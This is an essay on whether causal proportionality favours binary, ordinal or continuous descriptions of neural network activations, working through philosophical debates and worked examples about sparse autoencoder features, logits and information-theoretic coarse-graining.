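# Proportional causes and graded neural activations: binary, ordinal or continuous variables

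## What does proportionality ask of a cause, and what makes activations a hard case?

Some philosophers require causes to be proportional to their effects, meaning that a cause should be specific enough for its effect but no more specific than the effect requires. Stephen Yablo introduced this requirement in *Mental Causation* (1992), and philosophers of science have since used it to argue about how much detail a causal explanation should include. The textbook examples mostly concern properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as whether a target is red or whether a bolt snaps suddenly. Activations in an artificial neural network are real numbers, yet researchers who study how a language model arrives at its output often describe them as present or absent, for example by reporting that a "feature" for some topic was "on" while the model produced a sentence. Proportionality raises the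 question of whether such a description identifies the cause of the output or omits part of that cause.

### Yablo's two conditions

Woodward's blog post *Proportionality* (2021) gives a version of the standard example. A trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets, and she now pecks at a scarlet one. "The red colour caused her to peck" seems a better claim than "the scarlet colour caused her to peck", since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. "She pecked because the target had some colour or other" has the opposite fault of being too general, because she would have ignored a green target.

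Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates because scarlet is a more specific way of being red, just as red is a more specific way of being coloured. Quantities have the same structure. In an example from *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, having a length is the determinable and having a length of precisely 2.5 millimetres is a determinate.

Yablo's later paper, *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, divides proportionality into two requirements. The effect must require the cause, meaning that nothing less would have produced it, and the cause must be enough for the effect, meaning that nothing more was needed. Yablo makes both precise using screening off. One candidate cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. As Rubenstein (2024) puts it in *Proportionality in Causation,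 Part I*, a cause is enough for its effect when it screens off all of its determinates, and the effect requires the cause when none of its determinables screens off the cause.

In Sophie's case, red passes both parts of the test. She would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet, and scarlet was more specific than the pecking required. Being coloured was not enough, because she would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red, so "coloured" does not screen off red.

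Yablo used the principle to address a problem about minds. If a state of my brain already guarantees that I wince, my pain can seem to play no part in causing the wince. He answers that I would still have winced if the same pain had come about through a somewhat different brain state, so the pain is better proportioned to the wince than the brain state is. Other philosophers have used the idea to defend high-level explanation in general. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* uses Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that will not fit into a round hole. The two shapes explain the failure, and a complete physical description of the peg and hole would obscure that explanation with detail. Explaining a language model in terms of a few features, rather than listing every number it computed, has the same appeal.

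### A condition on causes or a virtue of explanations

Philosophers disagree about what follows when a cause fails the test. Rubenstein sorts their positions by whether they take proportionality to govern the truth of a causal claim, its value as an explanation, or only whether a speaker may properly assert it. If it governs truth, then "the scarlet colour caused her to peck" is false. Christian List, Peter Menzies and Michael Strevens hold views of this kind. Thomas Bontly defends the weakest reading, on which a speaker who mentions the exact shade merely suggests, misleadingly, that the shade mattered.

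Yablo's position is less clear than most summaries suggest. He has probably stated proportionality both as a necessary condition on causation and as a preference between candidate causes. Woodward reports that Yablo considers the scarlet claim false. Rubenstein thinks it is a mistake to attribute a strict necessary condition to Yablo, and cites a 1992 passage where Yablo says only that the more proportional of two candidates is normally preferable. But *Superproportionality* gives the principle the form "c causes e only if", which appears to state a necessary condition.

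James Woodward, whose version matters most for quantities, takes the milder line. Woodward (2021), in *Chapter 8*, a chapter of his book *Causation with a Human Face*, argues that a causal claim can satisfy proportionality to a greater or lesser degree, that a claim which satisfies it poorly may still be true, and that doing better on it gives a defeasible reason to prefer one claim to another. (He also observes in the blog post that nobody seems to have asked ordinary people which of the two claims about Sophie they prefer, though the experiment would be easy to run.)

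Suppose a feature in a neural network had a strength of 3.2 and the model then produced the word "Paris", but any strength above zero would have had the same result. On the strict reading, it is false that the strength of 3.2 caused the word. On Woodward's reading, this claim may be true, though less informative than it could be. On either reading, a researcher has to find out which other strengths would have led to a different word.

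### From properties to variables

Woodward works with variables where Yablo works with properties or events. A variable has a set of possible values, which can be numbers, and a causal claim describes how one variable would respond if an intervention changed another. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, describes an intervention as a process that sets a variable to some value independently of its usual causes and does not directly affect anything else in the causal structure. Let *Red* be 1 if the target is red and 0 if it has another colour, and let *Peck* be 1 if Sophie pecks and 0 if she does not. To say that the redness caused the pecking then means, roughly, that an intervention setting *Red* to 0 would have made *Peck* 0.

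Woodward's proposal, as quoted from the book in Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, compares candidate variables for the same effect. A variable is better to the extent that claims made with it avoid falsity and omission. A claim is guilty of falsity if it implies a dependence that does not exist, and of omission if it leaves out a real dependence that it ought to include.

As Blanchard explains, the scarlet claim can have either fault, depending on what one contrasts with scarlet. If the variable divides targets into scarlet and not scarlet, the claim falsely implies that Sophie would have ignored a crimson target. If it divides them into scarlet and cyan, everything the claim implies is true, but it implies nothing about the other colours. An earlier version of Woodward's principle also faulted a variable if some differences among its values made no difference to the effect,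 but he dropped that clause after an objection that depends on real-valued variables.

Variables differ in how many values they have and in what the differences between values mean. A binary variable has two values. An ordinal variable has ordered values, such as weak, moderate and strong, but there is no fact about whether the step from weak to moderate equals the step from moderate to strong. A continuous variable can take any real value in some range, and the distances between its values are meaningful. For example, the difference between 10 and 20 pounds equals the difference between 20 and 30. The same object can have variables of all three kinds. A picture's weight in pounds is continuous, its place in a ranking of the pictures in the house is ordinal, and whether it is too heavy for its hook is binary.

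### The picture and the hook

Hitchcock uses that last case to test proportionality on a quantity. A hook can hold up to 20 pounds, and a 32-pound picture hung on it falls. We could say "its weighing 32 pounds caused it to fall" or "its weighing more than 20 pounds caused it to fall". Although weight is continuous, the second claim looks better for the same reason that "red" looked better than "scarlet". A 25-pound picture would have fallen too. On the strict reading of proportionality, only the second claim is true.

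A binary variable such as "more than 20 pounds" is good only if its cut is in the right place, which depends on the hook. Rubenstein discusses a platform that collapses under loads above 1000 kilograms. A binary variable for whether the load is exactly 1600 kilograms gives the wrong answer for a load of 1200, and one that contrasts 1600 with 800 gives no answer for it.

Hitchcock himself does not think that the binary variable wins. He separates two jobs that "C caused E" runs together, namely recording what actually happened and describing how the effect depends on the cause. Let *W* be the weight in pounds and let *F* be 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it stays up. His explanation then has these parts:

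- *W* = 32
- *F* = *g*(*W*), where *g*(*W*) is 1 if *W* is greater than 20 and 0 otherwise
- therefore *F* = 1

The first line gives the exact weight, and the second shows that the exact weight did not matter. The account is true and leaves out nothing about the dependence, so by Woodward's standard it does as well as one that starts from the binary variable. Hitchcock adds a reason to prefer it. The binary variable is tailored to this one effect, whereas the weight in pounds also affects the cost of shipping the picture, whether he can lift it, and whether a hook rated for 40 pounds would hold. Yablo has conceded something similar, since Rubenstein quotes him as saying that one should trade proportionality off against naturalness.

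In his reply to Hitchcock's comment, Woodward accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that the two-part format captures the dependence equally well, and that a model with several effects may need the finer variable. But he thinks the question of grain, or how finely a variable should divide a thing's possible states, remains. For example, the pressure of a dilute gas depends, to a good approximation, on its temperature and volume, and once we have those, we don't need the position and momentum of each molecule. The same few variables can also be used to explain one another, whereas in the picture example, falling and lifting require different divisions. He concludes that we should probably judge grain for whole groups of variables together. That suggestion seems right for neural networks too, where a single quantity nearly always has many effects.

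### Activations, features and interventions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each input token, the network computes a long list of numbers in each of its layers in turn. Each of these is a real number, called the activation of a unit on that input. The activation along a direction in a layer is a weighted sum of the activations of that layer's units. After the last layer, the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The next token is either the one with the highest logit or one drawn at random according to those probabilities.

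Single units rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for directions that do. A feature is a direction in activation space, or an entry in a dictionary of such directions, that researchers take to stand for something, such as text in French or the city of Paris. A common way to find features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of one layer. It learns to rewrite each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

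**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that feature is active on a given input. The dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries, but nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one input. Designs differ in how they produce the zeros. In JumpReLU, each feature has a learned threshold below which its value becomes zero.

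These numbers are unusually easy to intervene on. A researcher can stop the computation at a layer, overwrite a value, resume the computation and compare the new logits with the original ones. She can set a feature's activation to zero (ablation), replace it with its value on a different input, or add a multiple of **d** to push it higher than it would ever go by itself. This is close to what Blanchard's definition of an intervention requires, except for the clause that nothing else may change directly. A dictionary with more directions than the layer has units cannot have all its directions at right angles to one another, so a push along one is also a small push along some others.

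### What "the feature is on" leaves open

Saying that a feature is on means that its *f* is greater than zero. Like "more than 20 pounds", this replaces a continuous variable with a binary one. The 20-pound threshold came from the hook, and so from how the effect responds to the cause. The threshold at zero comes instead from the autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few features. It need not mark a change in how the language model's later layers respond to different strengths of the feature.

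Suppose that, with everything else held fixed, each unit of a feature's strength adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris", so strengths of 1, 4 and 8 add 0.5, 2 and 4. If the effect we want to explain is the logit, the proportional variable is the strength itself. The binary variable "on" has the fault of omission, because it groups together strengths whose effects differ eightfold. Now suppose the effect is whether "Paris" gets the highest score, and that without the feature it trails its only serious rival by 1.5. "Paris" comes out ahead once the strength exceeds 3, so the proportional variable is binary, as it was for the hook, but it is "stronger than 3" rather than "on". "On" has the fault of falsity here, because it includes strengths of 1 and 2, at which the rival stays ahead. It would be adequate only if the feature's strength were above 3 whenever it was active.

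An ordinal variable could also be the right choice. A stronger activation may always raise the logit, but by amounts that vary so much between sentences that only the order of the strengths generalizes. Later layers may also use the same activation in many computations, each with its own threshold or none, so a division that suits one effect may not suit any other.

So "the feature is on" treats a real number as a property that is either present or absent, like the redness of Sophie's target. This may be legitimate, but the autoencoder's zeros are not enough to justify it. Justifying it requires evidence that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, across all the strengths counted as "on".

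## What does proportionality recommend when the cause can take any real value?

Suppose an effect *E* depends on an activation *a* and nothing else relevant varies, so that *E* = *f*(*a*) for some function *f*. We can find the proportional cause by grouping the values of *a* according to the value of *E* they produce. These groups are called the level sets of *f*. A variable that records only which group *a* is in is the coarsest variable that loses nothing relevant to *E*. If we merged two groups, the variable would no longer determine which of two effects follows, and if we split one, it would distinguish between activations that have the same effect.

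Yablo's two conditions lead to the same groups. A group is enough for its effect because every value in it produces that effect, and the effect requires the group because any wider range would include values that produce something else. For Hitchcock's picture and hook, the method recovers the cause "weighing more than 20 pounds".

There are exactly as many groups as there are values of *E* that *a* can produce. We can describe these groups without mentioning their effects, so the method does not circularly explain the picture's fall by its having the kind of weight that makes pictures fall. Anyone can check on a scale whether a picture weighs more than 20 pounds, but finding out that the boundary is at 20 and not 25 takes an experiment or a look at the hook's packaging.

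### Five shapes of dependence

Whether the resulting variable is binary, continuous or something else depends on the shape of *f*.

| Shape of *f* | Example | Activations that go together | Proportional variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | *E* is 1 if *a* is above 1.5, otherwise 0 | All those up to 1.5, and all those above | Two values |
| Staircase | *E* goes up by 1 as *a* passes 1, 2 and 3 | All those between one jump and the next | Four values |
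| Strictly increasing curve | *E* = 2*a* − 3 | None | The exact activation |
| ReLU | *E* is 0 up to *a* = 1, then *a* − 1 | All those up to 1 | "Off", or the exact activation |
| Rise and fall | *E* = *a*(4 − *a*) | Pairs such as 1 and 3 | The distance of *a* from 2 |

The price of postage depends only on a parcel's weight band, so weights in the same band can be merged. But when an effect strictly increases with activation, no two activations have the same effect, so there are no values to merge.

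ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a standard function that networks apply to the values of their units. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged (in the table, the bend is at 1 instead of 0). Income tax with a personal allowance has the same shape, because people who earn less than the allowance owe nothing, while above it every extra pound changes the bill. The proportional variable is then a hybrid, with a single "off" value for all activations below the bend, which have the same effect, and a separate value for each activation above it, because "on" alone would leave out what determines the size of the effect.

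A curve that rises and falls produces groups with gaps. In the table's example, activations of 1 and 3 both give an effect of 3, but 2 gives 4. If the effect is binary, a group can consist of separate ranges. A houseplant might live on 1 to 3 litres of water a month and die on less or more. The proportional cause of its death is then "less than 1 litre or more than 3", even if somebody actually overwatered it.

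### One activation and several effects

For a case closer to a language model, suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", and that "Paris" and "London" are the only tokens with any chance of coming next. Let *L* be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "London", and let *a* be the activation of some feature, which can be anywhere from 0 to 4. As long as the rest of the network stays the same,

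*L* = 2*a* − 3

On this occasion *a* is 2.7, so *L* is 2.4. The model uses greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs the token with the highest logit. It therefore outputs "Paris" whenever *L* is above 0, and so whenever *a* is above 1.5. (At exactly 1.5 the two tokens tie, and we can let "London" win.)

Proportionality recommends saying that the model output "Paris" because *a* was above 1.5. Saying that *a* was 2.7 is too specific, since an activation of 3.5 would have had the same result. Saying that *a* was above 0 is not specific enough, since with *a* at 1, *L* would have been −1 and the output "London".

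Now suppose we want to explain *L* itself. An activation of 2.6 would have made *L* 2.2 instead of 2.4, so the explanation must cite the exact activation. "Above 1.5" is compatible with any *L* from just over 0 up to 5.

Or suppose a researcher reports *L* in three bands, with "London" clearly ahead when *L* is below −1, "Paris" clearly ahead when it is above 1, and no clear leader in between. The cause then also has three values: *a* below 1, *a* from 1 to 2, and *a* above 2. "Paris" was clearly ahead because *a* was above 2.

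Even "above 0" is proportional to some effect. *L* is −3 when the feature is off, and any activation raises it. If the question is only whether the feature made some difference to *L*, then "the feature was on" is the right answer.

How finely we should describe the cause therefore depends on which effect we want to explain, and it makes little sense to call a feature "binary" without saying for which effect. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that the choice of effect partly reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks that no theory of explanation can avoid this. That doesn't make the right description of the cause subjective, because once we have chosen the token as the effect, the boundary is at 1.5 whatever the investigator's interests are.

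### Grouping by what interventions do

In these examples each activation leads to exactly one output. Often it only makes some outputs more probable than others, and Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, describe a version of the grouping that covers such cases. It comes from causal feature learning, a method that researchers in computer vision developed for working out which differences among the pixels of an image matter to some behaviour. Two values of the cause go together if interventions that set them give the effect the same probabilities:

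*a*₁ ~ *a*₂ if and only if P(*E* | do(*a*₁)) = P(*E* | do(*a*₂))

Here "~" means "belongs in the same group as", and P(*E* | do(*a*)) stands for the probabilities of *E*'s values after an intervention sets the cause to *a*. These can differ from the probabilities observed without intervening. For example, on sentences where a Paris feature is strong, other France-related features are probably strong too, and they cause part of the output.

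In their terminology, a cause variable has definite effects if the probabilities depend only on which value the variable takes, not on how one brings it about. Otherwise it is ambiguous. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Turn the feature on" is ambiguous because a researcher can follow it by setting *a* to 1, which gives "London", or to 3, which gives "Paris". "Set *a* above 1.5" is definite as far as the token is concerned.

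Eberhardt and colleagues admit only definite variables, which corresponds to Yablo's condition that a cause be enough for its effect. Among those, they prefer the coarsest. They need this preference because splitting a definite group always yields definite groups, so definiteness alone gives no reason to choose a variable coarser than the exact value.

The assumption that the cause has finitely many possible states is only for simplicity. The definition works just as well when the cause can take any real value, but nobody can intervene at every real number between 0 and 4. In practice, a researcher would try a sample of strengths and infer where the boundaries lie.

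Grouping by probabilities can also change whether a binary variable is enough. Suppose our model samples its next token from the probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one. With only two candidates, the probability of "Paris" is 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), which is about 27% when *a* is 1, 92% when it is 2.7 and 98% when it is 3.5. Every increase in *a* raises this probability. The effect still has only two values, "Paris" and "London", but the proportional cause is now the exact activation, unless we ignore small differences in probability.

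One good reason to prefer the coarsest definite variable is that it allows a more informative claim. If any activation above 1.5 leads to "Paris", then an activation of 2.7 does too, but the reverse does not follow. Adding detail to the description of a cause makes the causal claim weaker, just as "if it rains on a Tuesday, the match is off" is weaker than "if it rains, the match is off".

In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro (2012) argue against the requirement on the ground that causal claims are contrastive. They direct this argument at those who base proportionality on the meaning of causal statements and at those who base it on pragmatics. A contrastive claim compares the cause and the effect with alternatives, as in "*a*'s being 2.7 rather than 1 caused the output to be 'Paris' rather than 'London'". This claim is true and seems acceptable despite the exact number, but it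 becomes false if we replace 1 with 3.5. So the choice of contrast seems to matter, not how specific the value is.

That seems right for a single contrast. But "above 1.5 rather than not" implies every contrast between an activation above 1.5 and one that isn't, including the contrast between 2.7 and 1. That one contrast implies nothing about an activation of 2. Someone who agrees that causal claims are contrastive can still prefer the claim that covers all the contrasts.

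### The grain of the effect

Eberhardt and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where we know what we can do and want to know what it will cause. Somebody who has only scarlet food may want to know what it will do to Sophie, and "nothing, because scarlet is not proportional to pecking" would be a silly answer. They propose choosing the most specific effect that the given cause is enough for. Scarlet food is enough for both "pecking" and "touching the food", so "pecking" is the better answer because it is more specific.

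In the Eiffel Tower example, a researcher who can set *a* exactly should describe the effect as a value of *L*. A researcher who can only push *a* past 1.5, without controlling how far, should describe the effect as the token. The general advice is to make the cause as coarse as possible and the effect as fine as possible while keeping the relation between them definite.

But there may be no single best description of an effect. Suppose one setting of a cause is ambiguous between two sets of probabilities for four outcomes, (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). If we merge the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth, each merged outcome has a probability of 0.5 either way, so the effect becomes definite. Merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth works equally well. Neither description is finer than the other, so the advice gives no reason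 to choose between them.

A very specific effect can also give a false sense of precision. Suppose a feature's strength changes how often a model names a French city, but at every strength the model names Paris twice as often as Lyon. We could list "Paris" and "Lyon" as separate effects with definite probabilities, even though the feature doesn't control which of the two appears. Eberhardt and colleagues would allow us to merge them for that reason. They think nothing similar happens with causes.

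### Order and distance

Sorting activations into groups does not put the groups in order or fix any distances between them. In the example with three bands, we could label the groups 0, 1 and 2, or 7, −3 and 100, and either set of labels would predict the band perfectly. We therefore need a further criterion to call the resulting variable ordinal.

We could order the groups by their activations or by their effects. If each group is an unbroken range of activations, one group lies wholly above another. Each group also corresponds to one value of *E*, and those values may have an order. The two orders agree for a step, a staircase that only goes up, or an increasing curve, but not when the curve rises and falls. The pair of activations 1 and 3 is neither above nor below the pair 0 and 4, though it produces a larger effect.

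It seems reasonable to call a cause ordinal for a given effect if the two orders agree and we rely only on them. We can then make claims such as "moving up a group never lowers *L*", which would be meaningless for groups without an order.

Showing that an effect depends on the exact activation does not show that equal steps in the activation make equal differences to the effect. In the formula *L* = 2*a* − 3, raising *a* by 0.5 always raises *L* by 1. If *L* were the cube of *a*, the exact activation would still be the only proportional cause, because different activations have different cubes. But raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 would raise *L* by about 0.1, and raising *a* from 3.5 to 4 would raise *L* by about 21. Even if every real number between 0 and 4 were given its own random label, the labels would still identify every group, but one could not use them to tell which of two activations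 is stronger.

### Is the coarser variable better, or only allowed?

The preference for coarse variables is the part of this account that other philosophers are most likely to reject. In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo imagine a light bulb that can be controlled by either a two-position switch or a ten-position dial. Five of the dial's positions turn the bulb on and five turn it off. They observe that the switch and the dial do equally well on Woodward's current version of proportionality, because each gives full control over the bulb. His 2010 version included a clause, since dropped, under which the dial would have done worse because it has redundant positions.

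Woodward dropped the old clause because of an objection from Sober and Shapiro. They describe a real-valued variable *X* that influences another variable, *Y*. *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22, while other values of *X* lead to other values of *Y*. Under the old clause, there would be something wrong with the claim "*X*'s being 3 caused *Y* to be 6", just because *Y* would also have been 6 if *X* had been 22. Woodward finds it absurd to deny that claim, and misguided to think less of a causal relation because its function isn't one-to-one.

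He now thinks that proportionality permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. As with Hitchcock's two-part explanation of the picture's fall, "*a* was 2.7, and anything above 1.5 leads to 'Paris'" is as good an explanation as "*a* was above 1.5", or at worst a less economical one. The argument from informativeness doesn't favor the coarse variable here, because it compares bare claims of the form "this caused that", while this explanation combines the exact activation with a rule that covers every other value.

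On both views, a variable should be no coarser than the groups, so "the feature was on" is a poor explanation of "Paris". The views differ only over whether being finer than the groups is a fault.

Coarse variables are in one respect harder to justify for neural networks than for pigeons or gases. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that fundamental physical causes would best satisfy the later version of Woodward's principle. Woodward's answer is that such explanations are never available, because nobody knows the precise physical state of a pigeon or the precise laws. But a researcher can print a network's exact activations to as many decimal places as the computer stores, so she needs a different reason, such as economy, to prefer "above 1.5" to 2.7.

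### Causes that are too general

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality either fails to favour coarse variables or favours ones so coarse that they explain almost nothing. She considers a car that takes a bend at 50 miles per hour and crashes, as it would have at any speed above 30. One could explain the crash with a variable whose values are "above 30" and "not above 30", or with one whose only values are 50 and 20. The second variable's values also match the two outcomes one to one, so Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality gives no reason to prefer the first.

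This half of her argument is fairly easy to answer. By Woodward's later standard, the second variable leaves too much out, as did the one with only scarlet and cyan. Those who prefer the coarsest definite variable can add that the second variable is a finer version of the threshold, since 50 is a way of being above 30 and 20 is a way of not being above 30.

Franklin-Hall expects the reply that a good variable should cover all the possibilities, but thinks this leads to something worse. A pigeon that pecks at red targets might also peck when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum with an electrode. "There was a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation" then covers more possibilities than "there was a red target". Similarly, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits would have to cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an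 earthquake" instead of the growing number of foxes. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia" because they are so abstract that they hardly mention what actually happened.

She also considers whether preferring stable causal relations would keep explanations at a sensible level. A relation is more stable the fewer background conditions it needs. The long disjunction is less stable than its parts because it needs light for the red target, moving air for the smell of the food, and so on. But one can write those conditions into the cause ("a red target in good light, or food in moving air, or…"). No background condition could then disrupt the relation, though the explanation would be even further from anything a scientist would say.

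Woodward replies that the disjunction combines several variables that we ought to keep separate. Two variables are distinct if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. An experimenter can tickle a pigeon whether or not it sees a red target, and can block one route to pecking, say by blindfolding the bird, while leaving the others open. A single combined variable does not represent what would happen under these interventions.

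The same reply works for features. Suppose that a second feature, with activation *b*, also favours "Paris", so that *L* = 2*a* + *b* − 3. If we group pairs of activations by the token they lead to, the coarsest variable is whether 2*a* + *b* is above 3. Let *a* be 2.7 and *b* be 1. If a researcher ablates the second feature, *L* is still 2.4 and the model still outputs "Paris". If she ablates the first, *L* drops to −2 and the output changes to "London". The lumped variable does not distinguish the contributions of the two features, so we should keep *a* and *b* separate. (The second feature also moves the boundary for the first. With *b* at 1, *a* only has to be above 1.)

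### Disjunctions within a single quantity

Keeping variables apart does not help with the houseplant, because the amount of water is a single variable. If somebody gave the plant 5 litres, "because it got less than 1 litre or more than 3" is still an odd explanation of its death. One remedy is to require that a cause be cohesive, and to look for the most general cohesive cause that is enough for the effect. A set of real numbers is cohesive if it contains every value between any two of its members. This rules out "less than 1 litre or more than 3" but allows "more than 3 litres".

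The test has to apply to the values rather than the words used to describe them. "Red or orange" contains an "or" but covers a single stretch of the spectrum, and we could easily coin one word for "less than 1 litre or more than 3", which covers two separate ranges.

Requiring cohesion gives the cause three values (too little water, enough and too much), even though the plant either lives or dies. These values have an order, which the original two groups did not. The requirement also fits Woodward's judgement about Sober and Shapiro's example. When *X* is 3, the most general cohesive cause of *Y*'s being 6 is that *X* was 3, since 22 is too far from 3 to be grouped with it.

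I doubt that causes always have to be cohesive in this sense. A freezer alarm might sound when the temperature is more than two degrees from the freezer's setting in either direction. "The temperature was more than two degrees off" explains the alarm well, though it covers two ranges with a gap between them. Presumably this works because part of the alarm measures the distance from the setting, which makes that distance a variable in the mechanism. If a layer of a network computed how far *a* was from 2, we would have the same reason to accept a group made of separate ranges.

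What counts as a gap also depends on the space the values lie in. On a circle, 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. In a layer with thousands of units, a narrow bridge may join two regions that are otherwise far apart, and it may then be better to treat cohesion as a matter of degree.

### Keeping half of the principle

Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, would deal with odd disjunctions by restricting proportionality to reasonably natural causes. He imagines a man, Dougie, who wears a hat on weekdays. One Friday Dougie looks at his calendar and puts on his hat. The disjunctive cause, that the calendar showed Friday or a burglar forced him to wear a hat at gunpoint, is more general than the calendar's showing Friday, but it explains little apart from the hat. The calendar's showing Friday also explains why Dougie is in a good mood and why he goes to the liquor store.

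Thresholds on activations may do badly by this standard, since "above 1.5" is tailored to one effect, as "more than 20 pounds" was. The threshold would look more natural if several of the network's later computations changed at the same value.

Vaassen thinks the principle has another problem, which restricting it to natural causes does not solve. It seems true both that Dougie wore his hat because the calendar showed it was Friday and that he wore it because the calendar showed it was a weekday. Similarly, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, and also because he drank poison. If causes had to be no more specific than their effects require, the calendar showing Friday and Socrates drinking hemlock would not be causes. But suppose Dougie wears boots only on Fridays. Then it seems false that he wore his boots because the calendar showed it was a weekday, since on a Tuesday he would have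 worn ordinary shoes.

Vaassen concludes that we should keep the condition that a cause be enough for its effect and drop the condition that it be no more than enough. This is a problem for philosophers who wanted proportionality to show that physical details do not displace mental causes, because the remaining condition does not rule out the more detailed physical causes.

For activations, though, this half is enough to exclude "*a* was above 0" as a cause of the output "Paris", for the same reason that "weekday" doesn't explain the boots. So the objection to "the feature was on" does not depend on the disputed preference for coarse causes. This half allows "*a* was 2.7", "*a* was above 2" and "*a* was above 1.5" all to be causes.

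A researcher who says that the model output "Paris" because the feature was on may still be saying something true. Vaassen discusses the claim that Suzy's throw caused a window to shatter. We naturally take "Suzy's throw" to refer to her throwing a rock, and on that reading the claim is true. It would be false if the phrase meant only that she made a throwing motion, whether with a rock or a marshmallow. In the same way, "the feature's being on" may be a loose way of referring to the activation of 2.7. The researcher's claim is then true, but it gives us no reason to expect "Paris" the next time the feature is on.

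## How much detail may be dropped when the dependence is noisy or gradual?

When a language model samples its next token, a slightly stronger activation usually changes the token probabilities slightly. In the Eiffel Tower example, raising the activation from 3.5 to 3.6 raises the chance of "Paris" from 98.2% to 98.5%. Grouping activations by their exact effects therefore puts every value in its own group, so the variable stays continuous however little the differences matter.

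Suppose one mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.7 when one neural state realizes it, and 0.69 when a different neural state does. Strictly speaking, the mental state then has no definite effect. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, expect such small differences to be very common outside philosophers' examples. Even *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, which defends exact grouping, allows that one may sometimes compromise on proportionality for other aims.

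To group activations, we have to limit how much the chance of producing "Paris" varies within a whole group. With a limit of ten percentage points, the activations from 0 to 4 need at least ten groups, and we have some freedom about where to put the boundaries. It isn't enough to put two activations together whenever their chances differ by less than, say, one percentage point. That rule puts 3.5 with 3.6 and 3.6 with 3.7, and by small enough steps it connects an activation of 4 with an activation of 0, where the chance is only about 5%.

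Merging values that differ somewhat in their effects is lossy coarse-graining. To justify it, we need a way to measure the loss, and either a limit on the loss we will tolerate or a penalty for detail to weigh against it.

### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about an effect *E*, or its entropy, is

H(*E*) = −Σₑ P(*e*) log₂ P(*e*)

For an effect that either happens or doesn't, this is 1 bit if the chance is 50%, about 0.47 bits if the chance is 10% or 90%, and zero if the outcome is certain. The mutual information between a cause *C* and its effect is the average amount by which learning the value of *C* reduces the uncertainty about *E*. If interventions set the value of *C*, it equals

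I(*C*; *E*) = Σ꜀ Σₑ P(do(*c*)) P(*e* | do(*c*)) log₂ [P(*e* | do(*c*)) / P(*e*)]

Here P(do(*c*)) is how often the interventions set *C* to *c*, and P(*e*) is the overall probability of *e* across all of them.

The Brains Blog reports that Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed this quantity in 2017 as a measure of proportionality. According to Gebharter and Eronen, the 2017 proposal also has a second part, so a proportional cause should make I(*C*; *E*) as large as possible and H(*C* | *E*), the uncertainty that remains about the cause once we know the effect, as small as possible. The first condition favors informative causes, and the second discourages needless detail by favoring causes with as few values as possible corresponding to each value of the effect.

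The second part matters because the first can never favour a coarser variable. By the data-processing inequality, merging values of *C* cannot raise its mutual information with *E*. Suppose the chance of the effect is 0 at one strength and 0.1 at another, and both strengths are used equally often. If we know the strength, our average uncertainty about the effect is half of 0.469 bits, or 0.234. If we merge the two, we know only that the chance is 0.05, which leaves 0.286 bits. The uncertainty at the average chance is never less than the average of the separate uncertainties, and the two are equal only if the merged strengths have the same chance of producing the effect. Exact grouping therefore gives the coarsest variable that loses no information.

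This assumes that an intervention on the coarse variable produces the merged strengths in the same proportions as before. Without that assumption, the coarse variable can appear to carry more information than the fine one.

### Four strengths, two dependences

Suppose a researcher sets a feature's strength to 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and records whether the model names Paris. In a "steep" model, the chances of naming Paris at the four strengths are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. In an "even" model, they are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Both models name Paris half the time overall, so without knowing the strength, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether either model will name Paris.

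In the steep model, strengths 0 and 3 leave no uncertainty about the effect, while strengths 1 and 2 leave 0.469 bits each. The average is 0.234 bits, so the strength carries 0.766 bits of information about the effect. If we record only whether the strength is in the lower or upper half, the chances of the effect become 0.05 and 0.95. This binary variable carries 0.714 bits, which is 93% of the original amount. In the even model, the same split keeps 0.350 of 0.541 bits, or 65%.

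The table compares other ways of grouping the strengths.

| Groups | Bits in the steep model | Bits in the even model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.766 (100%) | 0.541 (100%) |
| 0 / 1 and 2 / 3 | 0.500 (65%) | 0.500 (92%) |
| 0 and 1 / 2 and 3 | 0.714 (93%) | 0.350 (65%) |
| 0 / 1, 2 and 3 | 0.311 (41%) | 0.311 (58%) |

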